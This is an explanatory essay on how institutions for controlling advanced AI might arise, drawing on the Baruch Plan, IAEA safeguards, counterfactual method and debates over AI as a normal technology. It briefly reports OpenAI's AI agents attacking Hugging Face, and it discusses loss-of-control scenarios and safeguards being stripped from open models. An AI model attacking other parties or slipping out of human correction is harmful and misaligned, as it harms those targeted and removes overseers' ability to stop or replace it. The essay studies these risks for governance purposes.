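# Institutions that could have kept advanced AI under human control, and how they might have arisen

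## What control requires, and how to reason about institutions that never existed

Institutions for controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the bodies, rules and agreements that could let people keep the power to correct, stop or replace AI systems as those systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They include inspectorates, licensing agencies, treaties, company policies and shared international projects. Some partly exist, and others exist only as drafts or in stories set in the future. By late 2026, nobody had built one that could keep AI under human control by itself. The nearest precedents come from nuclear energy and genetics, where scientists and governments tried to set common rules for a dangerous new technology.

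### The transition and the race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. "Human level" is a loose standard because it doesn't specify which humans or which skills. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre against building either kind of system, instead describes AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and competence at cognitive tasks. A Go-playing program is highly competent but narrow, and a small language model is general but weak. A system with high levels of all three properties could replace a person outright.

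The transition period runs from the arrival of AI that roughly matches humans to a settled state in which people either govern much stronger AI safely or reliably refrain from building it. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. It could happen without an attack if companies and governments handed so many decisions to AI that nobody could take them back.

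Fear of that outcome may not make anyone stop. Aguirre argues that whoever automates human labour could capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, and governments worry that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. A company or state that stops alone gives up the possible gains and removes little of the danger, because its rivals carry on. Each may prefer that everyone stop, but keep going because it has no assurance that the others will stop too.

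The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this an old problem in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all competed by cutting back on safety until regulation made them bear the costs of the harm. But that remedy needs a regulator with authority over the competitors, which companies have, at least potentially, and states do not.

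### Five tasks

An institution that could supply the missing assurance would have to do five things.

- See what developers are building. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside investigators had no access to the internal model largely responsible, and OpenAI had not kept about 10 per cent of the agents' logs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026).
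- Decide what may proceed. The US Food and Drug Administration does this when it rules on whether a high-risk medical device may go on sale.
- Halt what may not. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that stop trading automatically when prices fall too fast.
- Enforce the rules against violators. Regulators revoked the licence of the self-driving car company Cruise, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as a large part of the reason it fell behind its rival Waymo.
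- Restrain the overseers themselves. Governments could use AI to entrench their own power, and Aguirre, in the chapter *Engineering the future*, would therefore put any AI that a government develops under democratic oversight.

A body can do well at some of these tasks and fail at the rest. An inspectorate, for example, might see every project but lack the power to halt any of them. The last task also gets harder as the body gets better at the others, because an agency able to stop every rival project in the world would be a tempting target for capture.

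### How likely detection has to be

Verification means checking that a party keeps an agreement without having to trust its word. How good it must be depends on what cheating is worth. Suppose a party gains G if it cheats undetected, loses L if the others detect it, and gets nothing either way if it complies. If p is the chance of detection, the expected payoff from cheating is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

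and this is negative, so that cheating does not pay, when p exceeds G/(G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 20 per cent, so inspectors who catch a quarter of all cheats are good enough. If the prize grows to G = 50, as it might for a state that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance, and the penalty stays at 4, the threshold rises to 50/54, or about 93 per cent. To bring it back down to 20 per cent, the other parties would have to raise the penalty to 200, and it is hard to think of a sanction that large that anyone would dare to impose on a nuclear-armed state.

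The model leaves out several things. It treats detection as a single event, but a large project takes time, which gives inspectors repeated chances to notice it. If they have a 10 per cent chance in any one month, and the months are independent, they will notice a two-year project about 92 per cent of the time. But if they catch a cheat only after the system is finished, the cheat may already have the prize and escape the penalty. The model also gives compliance a payoff of zero, but a party that suspects its rivals of cheating expects to lose by complying, which raises the threshold. Finally, the model omits false alarms and the chance that a secret project escapes its makers' control, a danger that should lower G for anyone who takes it seriously.

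Aguirre is hopeful about verification because the strongest models need enormous amounts of compute (specialised chips and the calculations done on them). Only a handful of companies make the chips, so inspectors could work through the supply chain. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. If both arguments are right, an early agreement would be easier to police than a late one.

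### How institutions come to exist

A path of emergence is the chain of causes by which an institution comes into being. Six such paths recur in nuclear energy, genetics and AI. Experts may take the initiative, as molecular biologists did in the 1970s when they held off on some of their own recombinant DNA experiments. An accident may frighten an industry into policing itself, as Three Mile Island did to American nuclear operators in 1979. Rivals may strike a bargain, though the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on the ownership of atomic energy in the 1940s. An institution may grow gradually, as international nuclear inspection did. Companies may bind themselves, as several developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) have done with published safety policies. A legislature may pass a statute, as the European Union did with its AI Act.

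These paths combine. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that makes a danger visible to those who can act. It may do no more than make it possible to pass a law that someone had already drafted.

Political scientists call such openings critical junctures. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), describe them as fairly short periods in which the economic, cultural, ideological and organisational pressures on political actors loosen. Powerful people then have more plausible options than usual, and their choices have longer-lasting effects. These effects last because of path dependence, in which alternatives become steadily harder to recover once people have arranged their affairs around one solution, as with the QWERTY keyboard layout. Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, finds that all the competing definitions share the idea that events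 in a short period of the distant past have a crucial effect on much later outcomes.

Scholars disagree about how much choices made at a critical juncture matter. Capoccia and Kelemen complain that studies of whole political systems often trace the outcome to conditions that existed before the juncture began. On that account, the decision-makers had little to decide. The same doubt applies to every supposed turning point, meaning a decision where a small and plausible change would have produced a different institution.

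### Testing claims about what might have happened

Nearly every causal claim implies a counterfactual, as Levy points out in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015). Someone who blames one leader for a treaty's failure, for example, implies that another leader might have signed it. Historical records cannot be used to confirm what would have followed from a decision nobody took, and the historian E. H. Carr dismissed such speculation as a parlour game. But counterfactuals are hard to avoid, especially when there are few real cases. In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991), Fearon observed that researchers with few cases routinely test a cause by imagining a case without it.

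In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) discusses each in turn. The first criterion is that an argument should be clear about what changes and what follows. For example, Austria might have responded differently if the assassin of Archduke Franz Ferdinand had missed in 1914 than if he had killed only the archduke's wife.

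The second criterion is logical consistency, which means the reasoning must not conflict with the change it starts from. Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because someone would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars that early would surely have built railways too.

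The third criterion is the minimal-rewrite rule, which is to alter as few well-established facts as possible. Levy's example is the 2000 US presidential election, where a few ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 fails the test, because whatever produced it would have changed so much else that nobody could trace the effects. The remaining criteria are that the link between cause and effect must agree with established theory and statistical patterns, and must have implications testable against other real events.

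The demand for established theory is the weakest of these. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, answers that international relations has no generally accepted theories to be consistent with, and asks only that writers state their assumptions. Virmajoki defends some far-fetched changes, since even an impossible one can reveal a cause. He keeps the minimal-rewrite rule for arguments that events could have gone otherwise, and any claim about a missed chance to control AI needs such an argument. Levy's practical test for these claims is how close leaders came to making the other choice. The closer they came, the smaller the rewrite, so minutes and memoirs that show they considered it are important evidence.

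A small change in the cause does not guarantee a different result. Frank Harvey, in a study that Levy discusses, concluded that a President Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too. Even when the result does change, events can later return to their old course. Lebow discusses a suggestion by Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker that the Spanish Armada could have conquered England in 1588, but that the English would soon have thrown off Spanish rule. A control institution created by one lucky vote could be just as short-lived.

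Counterfactual reasoning is also prone to bias. People who know how events turned out tend to think they had to turn out that way. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when every more violent end became impossible. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the experts judged the outcome markedly more open to chance when they answered the second. Considering alternative outcomes can therefore reduce hindsight bias, though the result means that judgments depend on how the question is framed. Levy also warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", which writers build to suit their politics. For example, anyone who wants international control of AI has a motive to believe that international control of atomic energy nearly succeeded.

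Detailed scenarios about AI, such as those that the AI Futures Project and entrants to a Future of Life Institute contest have written, become less likely with each added detail, even though the detail makes them more vivid. If each step has a 50 per cent chance given the steps before it, a five-step scenario has about a 3 per cent chance of happening, and an eight-step scenario has less than half of one per cent. A scenario is therefore poor evidence that an institution will arise, and no evidence that it would hold together under strain.

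A counterfactual can still expose a missing step. Before the year 2000, New York City officials rehearsed a widespread computer failure that they were confident would not happen, because the exercise gave them useful data on how city agencies would cope. Lebow, following Steven Weber, values counterfactuals as "learning devices" in this sense. He also separates plausible worlds, which a reader can reach from the real one by small steps, from "miracle" worlds, which have no such route. A blueprint for a global AI agency is a miracle world if it doesn't explain who would agree to the agency and why. Engineers and lawyers can learn from it whether the design would work, but not whether anyone could have gotten it adopted.

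### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the premise that AI calls for exceptional institutions. They compare it to electricity, whose benefits took decades to show up in productivity figures because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and their work around it. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but deny that capability has to turn into power, since people decide which systems and decisions an AI may affect. They would control AI through familiar engineering and management practices such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and access rights limited to the minimum each system needs. They reject superintelligence, at least as people usually conceive it, as incoherent. As tests of their view, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading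 people to act against their own interest.

They therefore recommend a policy of resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb shocks and keep functioning. It includes stronger defences where attacks land, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and several regulators instead of one. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and that a world that depends on a few models has single points of failure. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes of readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

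The two camps largely agree on the first of the five tasks, because transparency is useful whichever camp is right. Narayanan and Kapoor also take the fifth more seriously than many advocates of central control do. The camps disagree about whether a single authority should have the power to decide and to halt.

One critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, objects that *AI as Normal Technology* goes from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The second claim does not follow from the first. The critic still thinks some of the paper's policies may be right, because an abnormal technology makes it more urgent to keep defences ahead of attackers.

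Aguirre gives a reason why AI might break the pattern. Once AI systems do AI research as well as human researchers, progress inside the laboratories could accelerate out of control before the slow process of adoption has begun. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of research to rise gradually, and they think most of the danger comes from deployment. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against their view of where the danger lies, since an internal model was largely responsible, but a single incident short of catastrophe cannot settle the question.

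They concede that some of their measures, including open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one did appear. They advise pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. That readiness helps less with open release, because users can strip most safeguards out of an open model, as Aguirre notes, and nobody can recall the copies.

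## International ownership of atomic energy and the failure of the Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up in stages if an international authority took control of atomic energy everywhere. The experts who designed that authority wanted it to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The Soviet Union did not accept, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the episode for lessons that might apply to AI and concludes that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had enough causes to happen even without one or two of them.

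### The first proposals

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy before anyone had a working bomb. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project, the secret American bomb programme, and to open talks on control. He expected an arms race otherwise. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, he called for a free exchange of scientific information but did not explain how inspection would work or what would happen to existing bombs. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk, and Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

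In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior managers of American wartime science, warned Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. Stimson changed his mind several times about what to ask of Moscow in return for atomic information, and for a while he wanted liberal reforms inside the Soviet Union. In September 1945, a month after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and just before he retired, he proposed a simpler bargain to the Cabinet. The Soviets would not build a bomb, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. Some of those present thought he wanted to give Stalin the bomb.

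Bush added the idea of stages that November. Countries would first exchange basic science, then admit United Nations inspectors while gradually disclosing their raw materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a version of this plan to Moscow in December, where Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). The General Assembly set it up in January 1946.

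The Americans now needed a detailed plan to put before it. Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary. The committee recruited five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. One of the five, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, taught the others how atomic energy worked and drafted most of the plan.

### An authority that would own the dangerous work

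The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious starting point, a treaty banning the bomb and inspectors to police it.

The consultants' main technical objection to inspection was that peaceful and military work are nearly identical through much of the process. A reactor that makes plutonium for power stations can also make it for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner intended. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors to check its staff as well as its instruments. Able scientists would not want the job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fail to recognise new ways of making a bomb. The consultants worried even more about politics. Foreigners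 questioning workers of every rank would cause constant friction, and any country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed giving a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, a monopoly on dangerous atomic work. The report called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and building the weapon. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest, some of it under licence. That included medical work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors and, eventually, power stations using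 fuel leased from the Authority.

Ownership would make cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be illegal whatever the ore was for, and opening one would itself be a "red light". The Authority's engineers would also learn a good deal about each country's work while helping to run its reactors. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, the Authority could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to let them in.

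None of this would stop a government from sending soldiers into the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants admitted that United Nations guards could offer only token resistance. They therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar facilities. The seizure would be public, and the country would gain no lasting head start. In terms of the detection threshold, international ownership would raise the chance of detecting a violation, and spreading the plants would reduce what a country could gain from one.

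The Authority would thus have been good at detecting what was being built and deciding what could proceed, but it could have done little to stop a determined government. The consultants left the response to other nations, "either alone or in concert". They also relied heavily on denaturing, a proposed method of mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs, though they conceded that a country could remove the additive with enough effort. After the government published the report on 28 March, others doubted that the method was safe at all. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, the State Department announced that General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, had gathered leading project scientists to assess it. Denaturing never worked as hoped. Without it, the licensed power stations, which the consultants expected to supply about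 half of all atomic power, would have counted as dangerous too.

### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. On 14 June 1946 he told the UNAEC that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", and then proposed a tougher version of the report's plan (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*).

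Baruch wanted violators to face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, which no country could escape by using its Security Council veto. His plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable. He also left mining and refining to private companies. This made a mine outside international ownership a weaker warning sign, because inspectors would again have to find out where the ore from lawful mines was going.

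Baruch's proposal to remove the veto got most of the attention. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates received the speech warmly, but many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it was pointless, because the other powers could already go to war if a great power broke the treaty, and a Security Council vote would not help if they were unwilling to fight. But the veto protected the Soviet Union from a Council in which the United States and its allies had a majority. Removing it would have done little to help enforce the treaty and would have taken away one of the few restraints on the countries enforcing it.

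Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal on 19 June. He called for a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy all existing bombs within three months of its coming into force. Violations would be crimes against humanity, but each country would set the penalties in its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would handle the exchange of information and compliance, and the veto would stay. The proposal had no equivalent to the Authority's ownership of mines and plants.

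By then the American government had largely given up on agreement, and both sides were negotiating for propaganda. Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov sounded conciliatory when he arrived in New York in October, but then used his General Assembly speech to attack both the plan and Baruch himself. The UNAEC voted on 31 December, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Ten members supported the American plan, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, so the abstentions amounted to a veto.

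### Who disarms first

The American and Soviet plans both promised a world in which no country had atomic bombs. The Americans would reduce their stockpile only after each stage of international control was working, while the Soviets wanted the bombs banned before control began.

Rivals can often get around this kind of problem by trading small, equal concessions, so that neither risks much at any one step. In 1946 the concessions were too different for this to work. The United States could stop halfway through dismantling its stockpile and start making bombs again, but once the Soviet Union had revealed where its mines and laboratories were, it could not take that information back. American bombers could also use the locations as targets. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress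 and American ignorance of their uranium. Baruch was asking the Soviets to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

The Americans also faced risks. Gromyko's plan would have required them to destroy their bombs and then trust a closed country to punish its own officials for building any. Even discussing the American plan was risky, because Acheson's committee estimated that the information other governments needed for the discussion could save a capable rival up to a year of a five-year bomb programme.

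Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have solved the problem. To reassure Washington, inspectors would have needed so much access that Stalin would have seen them as a threat to his regime's survival. A better sequence of stages could have reduced this conflict but not removed it.

### Three turning points

The earliest chance was to approach Stalin before the American and Soviet governments had fallen out. 1944 is a poor candidate by Levy's test of how close leaders came to choosing differently, because neither Roosevelt nor Churchill took Bohr's advice seriously. July 1945 is a better one, because Truman avoided telling Stalin clearly about the bomb at the Potsdam conference, and speaking more frankly would have been a small change.

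That conversation would probably have achieved little. Soviet spies had already reported on the Manhattan Project, so Stalin would have learned little except that Truman was willing to tell him. The historians Zaidi and Dafoe rely on find that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and that by "scientific exchange" he meant getting secrets out of the Americans. Most of this evidence concerns the period after Hiroshima, so it doesn't rule out an understanding in 1944, but there is no good evidence that one was possible. It is also not clear that things would have gone better if Roosevelt had lived longer. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think that Truman began his presidency more inclined to cooperate with the Soviets than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. Oppenheimer still believed in 1948 that Washington should have dealt with the Soviet leadership directly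 instead of through the United Nations.

The Americans could also have presented the Acheson-Lilienthal Report as written. This would have required only a different appointment, and Truman soon regretted choosing Baruch. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the Soviets as cautiously interested in the original report, whereas they rejected Baruch's version at once. But the original also required the Soviet Union to admit foreign geologists and hand over its mines, and it let the United States keep making bombs in the meantime. Stalin opposed all foreign inspection. The physicist D. V. Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. His recollection is late and he was an interested party, but it fits what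 historians have found elsewhere. Without Baruch, the talks would probably have been more polite but still have failed.

The Americans could also have disarmed earlier in the sequence. Acheson's covering letter left open when bomb production would stop, so Truman could, without contradicting the report, have promised to stop it on the day the Authority opened. This would have answered *Pravda*, which had asked why the United States should go on making bombs during most of the transition. The United States would also have given up less than it seemed, since it had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946. The number was kept secret from nearly everyone, including Truman, who was shocked at how low it was when Lilienthal told him in 1947.

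Truman was not close to making such a promise. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and was counting on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Historians believe that Gromyko's plan was itself propaganda and that he did not expect the Americans to accept it. An early American halt would have tested that belief. The record is thin, but Stalin would most likely have taken the concession, refused the inspectors and received more of the blame.

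Zaidi and Dafoe think that only much larger changes could have produced an agreement, such as military parity between the two countries or leaders who cared far more about the long term. They also list a successful American strike on the Soviet programme, for which the United States lacked both bombs and targets. A smaller change on their list comes from the historian Vladislav Zubok, who has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. This change satisfies the minimal-rewrite rule, but nobody knows what Stalin's successors would have done about the bomb.

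There is some reason to be cautious about calling the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", because historians know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and hindsight may bias the verdict. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Their attention could mean that they were open to a deal, but leaders running a propaganda campaign would also have followed the negotiations closely.

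### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe's most encouraging lesson is that governments can take radical proposals seriously. They name two favourable conditions: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense that ordinary politics has broken down. Hiroshima and the war had created both by 1946. Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos whom Summerscales interviewed, asks whether the world is now "in September 1945, for AI". By that date, anyone who read a newspaper knew what an atomic bomb did to a city. The accident risks of AI are harder to picture and more theoretical, so governments may not take radical proposals about AI seriously until a disaster has happened.

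But Hiroshima also made control harder. The bomb was now a proven weapon that only the United States had, and American officers did not want to lose it. Rivals who agreed on limits before anyone had a decisive AI system would have less to give up, and if they were roughly level, they might find it easier to design equal concessions. However, a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having.

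Groves's forecast of the Soviet bomb supports the lesson about secrecy independently of Hiroshima. He usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build one. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he would not discuss, and secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and other doubters from challenging him properly. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan calling for 196 bombs. AI research is far more open than the Manhattan Project, but companies still control what outsiders can learn about their unreleased models, as the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face discovered.

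Public opinion helped commit Truman to international control in late 1945, but pushed him towards secrecy and military control after news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946. In polls from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. Advocates of AI control should expect similar swings, and a spy scandal could set back their cause as much as an alarming AI incident advances it.

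Scientists supplied the ideas in 1946 but lost control of them. They had no effective response to the spy scandal or to Baruch's appointment, and they spent more of that year fighting over whether civilians or soldiers should run atomic energy in the United States than studying the international plan. AI experts could easily be drawn into similar domestic fights. Unlike the atomic scientists, many of them also work for the companies that an agreement would restrain.

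Cynical support is the part of this history that applies most directly to AI. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy away from Congress. Baruch's team preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the American lead to last for decades. People like these got the plan to the United Nations and then dropped it when it became inconvenient. A government or company that believes it is ahead in AI has the same reason to endorse talks and let them fail. Zaidi and Dafoe advise building a coalition broad enough to survive such defections, and suggest looking for allies among officials who, like Stimson, are about to leave office and have little to lose.

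The "red light" is harder to apply to AI. It worked on paper because uranium had few ordinary uses, so an unauthorised mine was suspicious in itself. Advanced chips have lawful uses almost everywhere, which complicates proposals for joint ownership of AI development. Even for uranium the idea soon became impractical, because by the 1950s prospectors had found more ore than any authority could hope to own. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took on the more modest job of checking what countries did with their own uranium.

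## Nuclear inspection, built up in stages

When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", according to David Fischer, a South African diplomat who helped draft its statute and worked there until 1982. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections used to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA 2025). Governments took forty years to give it the powers it has now, and they usually acted because their interests had shifted or because inspectors had missed something.

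### A weak start

Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* opens with President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower wanted the nuclear powers to give some of their material to an agency, which would pass it on to other countries for peaceful use and check what they did with it. By 1957 there was little demand for such a service, because nuclear material was plentiful, competitive nuclear power was further off than Eisenhower had imagined, and the United States was supplying friendly countries directly. By the end of 1959 it had agreements with 42 countries, and at first American officials did the checking. Western European countries set up a separate inspectorate, Euratom, partly to qualify for American fuel.

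At the conference on the agency's statute in October 1956, the Americans persuaded the Thai delegation to propose a clause allowing any member to invite inspectors into its own plants. Most delegates thought this was naive. Fischer, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1997), recalled wondering what nation "in its right mind would inflict safeguards upon itself". The agency now relies on that clause for its inspections in most of the world. Even so, the clause is a weak example of a turning point, because governments that later wanted inspection could have amended the statute.

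The agency approved its first safeguards agreement in January 1959, for a small Japanese reactor, over fierce opposition from several members of its governing board. The Soviet Union called safeguards a "spider's web" to trap developing countries. India distrusted foreign controls on its young nuclear programme, and some Euratom members feared a competitor. The first general rules, in 1961, covered only research reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. Governments could reject any inspector the agency proposed. They received at least a week's notice of routine visits, chose the inspector's route through the country and could send an official along.

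In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to support safeguards. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) suggests three reasons: the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis, a quarrel with China (which the Soviets had helped to build a bomb), and above all worry about West Germany's growing nuclear industry. The board soon extended the rules to reactors of every size, and by 1968 they covered almost every type of plant, including those that extract plutonium from used fuel.

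The Soviets had come to support nuclear inspections in other countries. Stalin had opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory in 1946, and the new rules did not send any there. Without the missile crisis, the change might have come later, but the Soviets would still have had a reason to make it, because West Germany was building reactors.

### What each side gave and got

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It distinguished five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) from all other countries, though France and China did not join until the early 1990s.

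The countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, known as full-scope safeguards. They kept the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and gained access to foreign fuel and technology and some assurance about their neighbours. The weapon states promised to share peaceful technology and work towards disarmament. In return they got fewer potential nuclear rivals and kept their bombs without having to accept inspections. All five later volunteered some plants for inspection, but they can withdraw material from safeguards, as NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains.

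West Germany and Japan objected to this inequality largely on commercial grounds. They feared inspectors might take industrial secrets from their plants, while their American, British and French competitors faced no such risk. To win them over, the agency's board adopted new rules in 1971 that were in some ways weaker than the old ones. Inspectors would visit less often and, on routine visits, see only agreed "strategic points" inside plants the government had declared.

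Trade gave these countries a strong reason to join anyway. The treaty barred its members from supplying nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons unless that material was under IAEA safeguards. In practice, Fischer writes, the United States could no longer legally fuel Belgian, Italian or West German reactors until those countries ratified the treaty and accepted full-scope safeguards. They and Japan ratified in 1975 and 1976. Security mattered as well, since the Soviet Union and some of West Germany's neighbours wanted inspectors there, and some East Asian countries wanted them in Japan. For many developing countries, inspection was a small burden because they had hardly any nuclear industry.

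India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by agreeing on common rules for nuclear sales, and they became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group could act quickly because it needed only the sellers' consent.

### How safeguards work

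A government first tells the agency what nuclear material it has and how its plants are designed. Plant operators keep accounts of everything that comes in and goes out, and inspectors compare the accounts with what is actually there. The difference is called material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

This should be zero, but it rarely is in plants that handle powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. The uncertainty is then 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs, so accounting alone could not show that nobody had taken any.

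A government that wanted to fool inspectors could falsify its records, borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection, or replace real fuel with dummies. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists all three methods. Inspectors therefore seal containers, leave cameras running between visits, and take samples for laboratory analysis.

The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. How quickly inspectors need to notice that this much is missing depends on how long it would take to turn it into metal bomb parts:

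| Starting material | Estimated time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

These estimates assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs. According to NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection times should roughly match the estimates, but the match can be loose. In a July letter, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that its goal is to notice a missing significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. A well-prepared country that started with metal could finish the parts in that time.

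### Successes and failures

In 1997 Fischer counted eight countries with declared or potential nuclear weapons, down from 14 in the late 1980s. South Africa had dismantled its bombs, Ukraine had given up those it inherited from the Soviet Union, and Argentina and Brazil had dropped the option of building any. Fischer attributes much of the change to the end of the Cold War and to new politics inside these countries, though inspection gave them a way to prove that they had changed. He also counted Iraq and North Korea among the countries that had given up nuclear weapons or been made to, but North Korea tested one in 2006.

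Iraq had ratified the treaty in 1969, but in 1991, after the Gulf War, the world learned that it had been running an extensive weapons programme that IAEA inspectors had not detected. The people who wrote the 1971 rules knew that a country might build secret plants, but they expected intelligence agencies to find them and a tip to lead to a special inspection. The IAEA had the power to make such inspections but hardly ever used it. Meanwhile, its staff and critics spent years arguing about whether anyone could keep accurate accounts of the material at large plutonium plants in Germany and Japan. Fischer called this preoccupation "mufomania", after MUF, the abbreviation for "material unaccounted for".

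Broader powers in 1971 might have exposed Iraq's secret nuclear program, but Fischer saw no possibility that governments would have let inspectors roam their countries looking for undeclared plants, and West Germany and Japan might have refused to join. A smaller change was possible: the agency could have made more use of special inspections, though it would still have needed a tip from some country's spies and a board willing to act on it.

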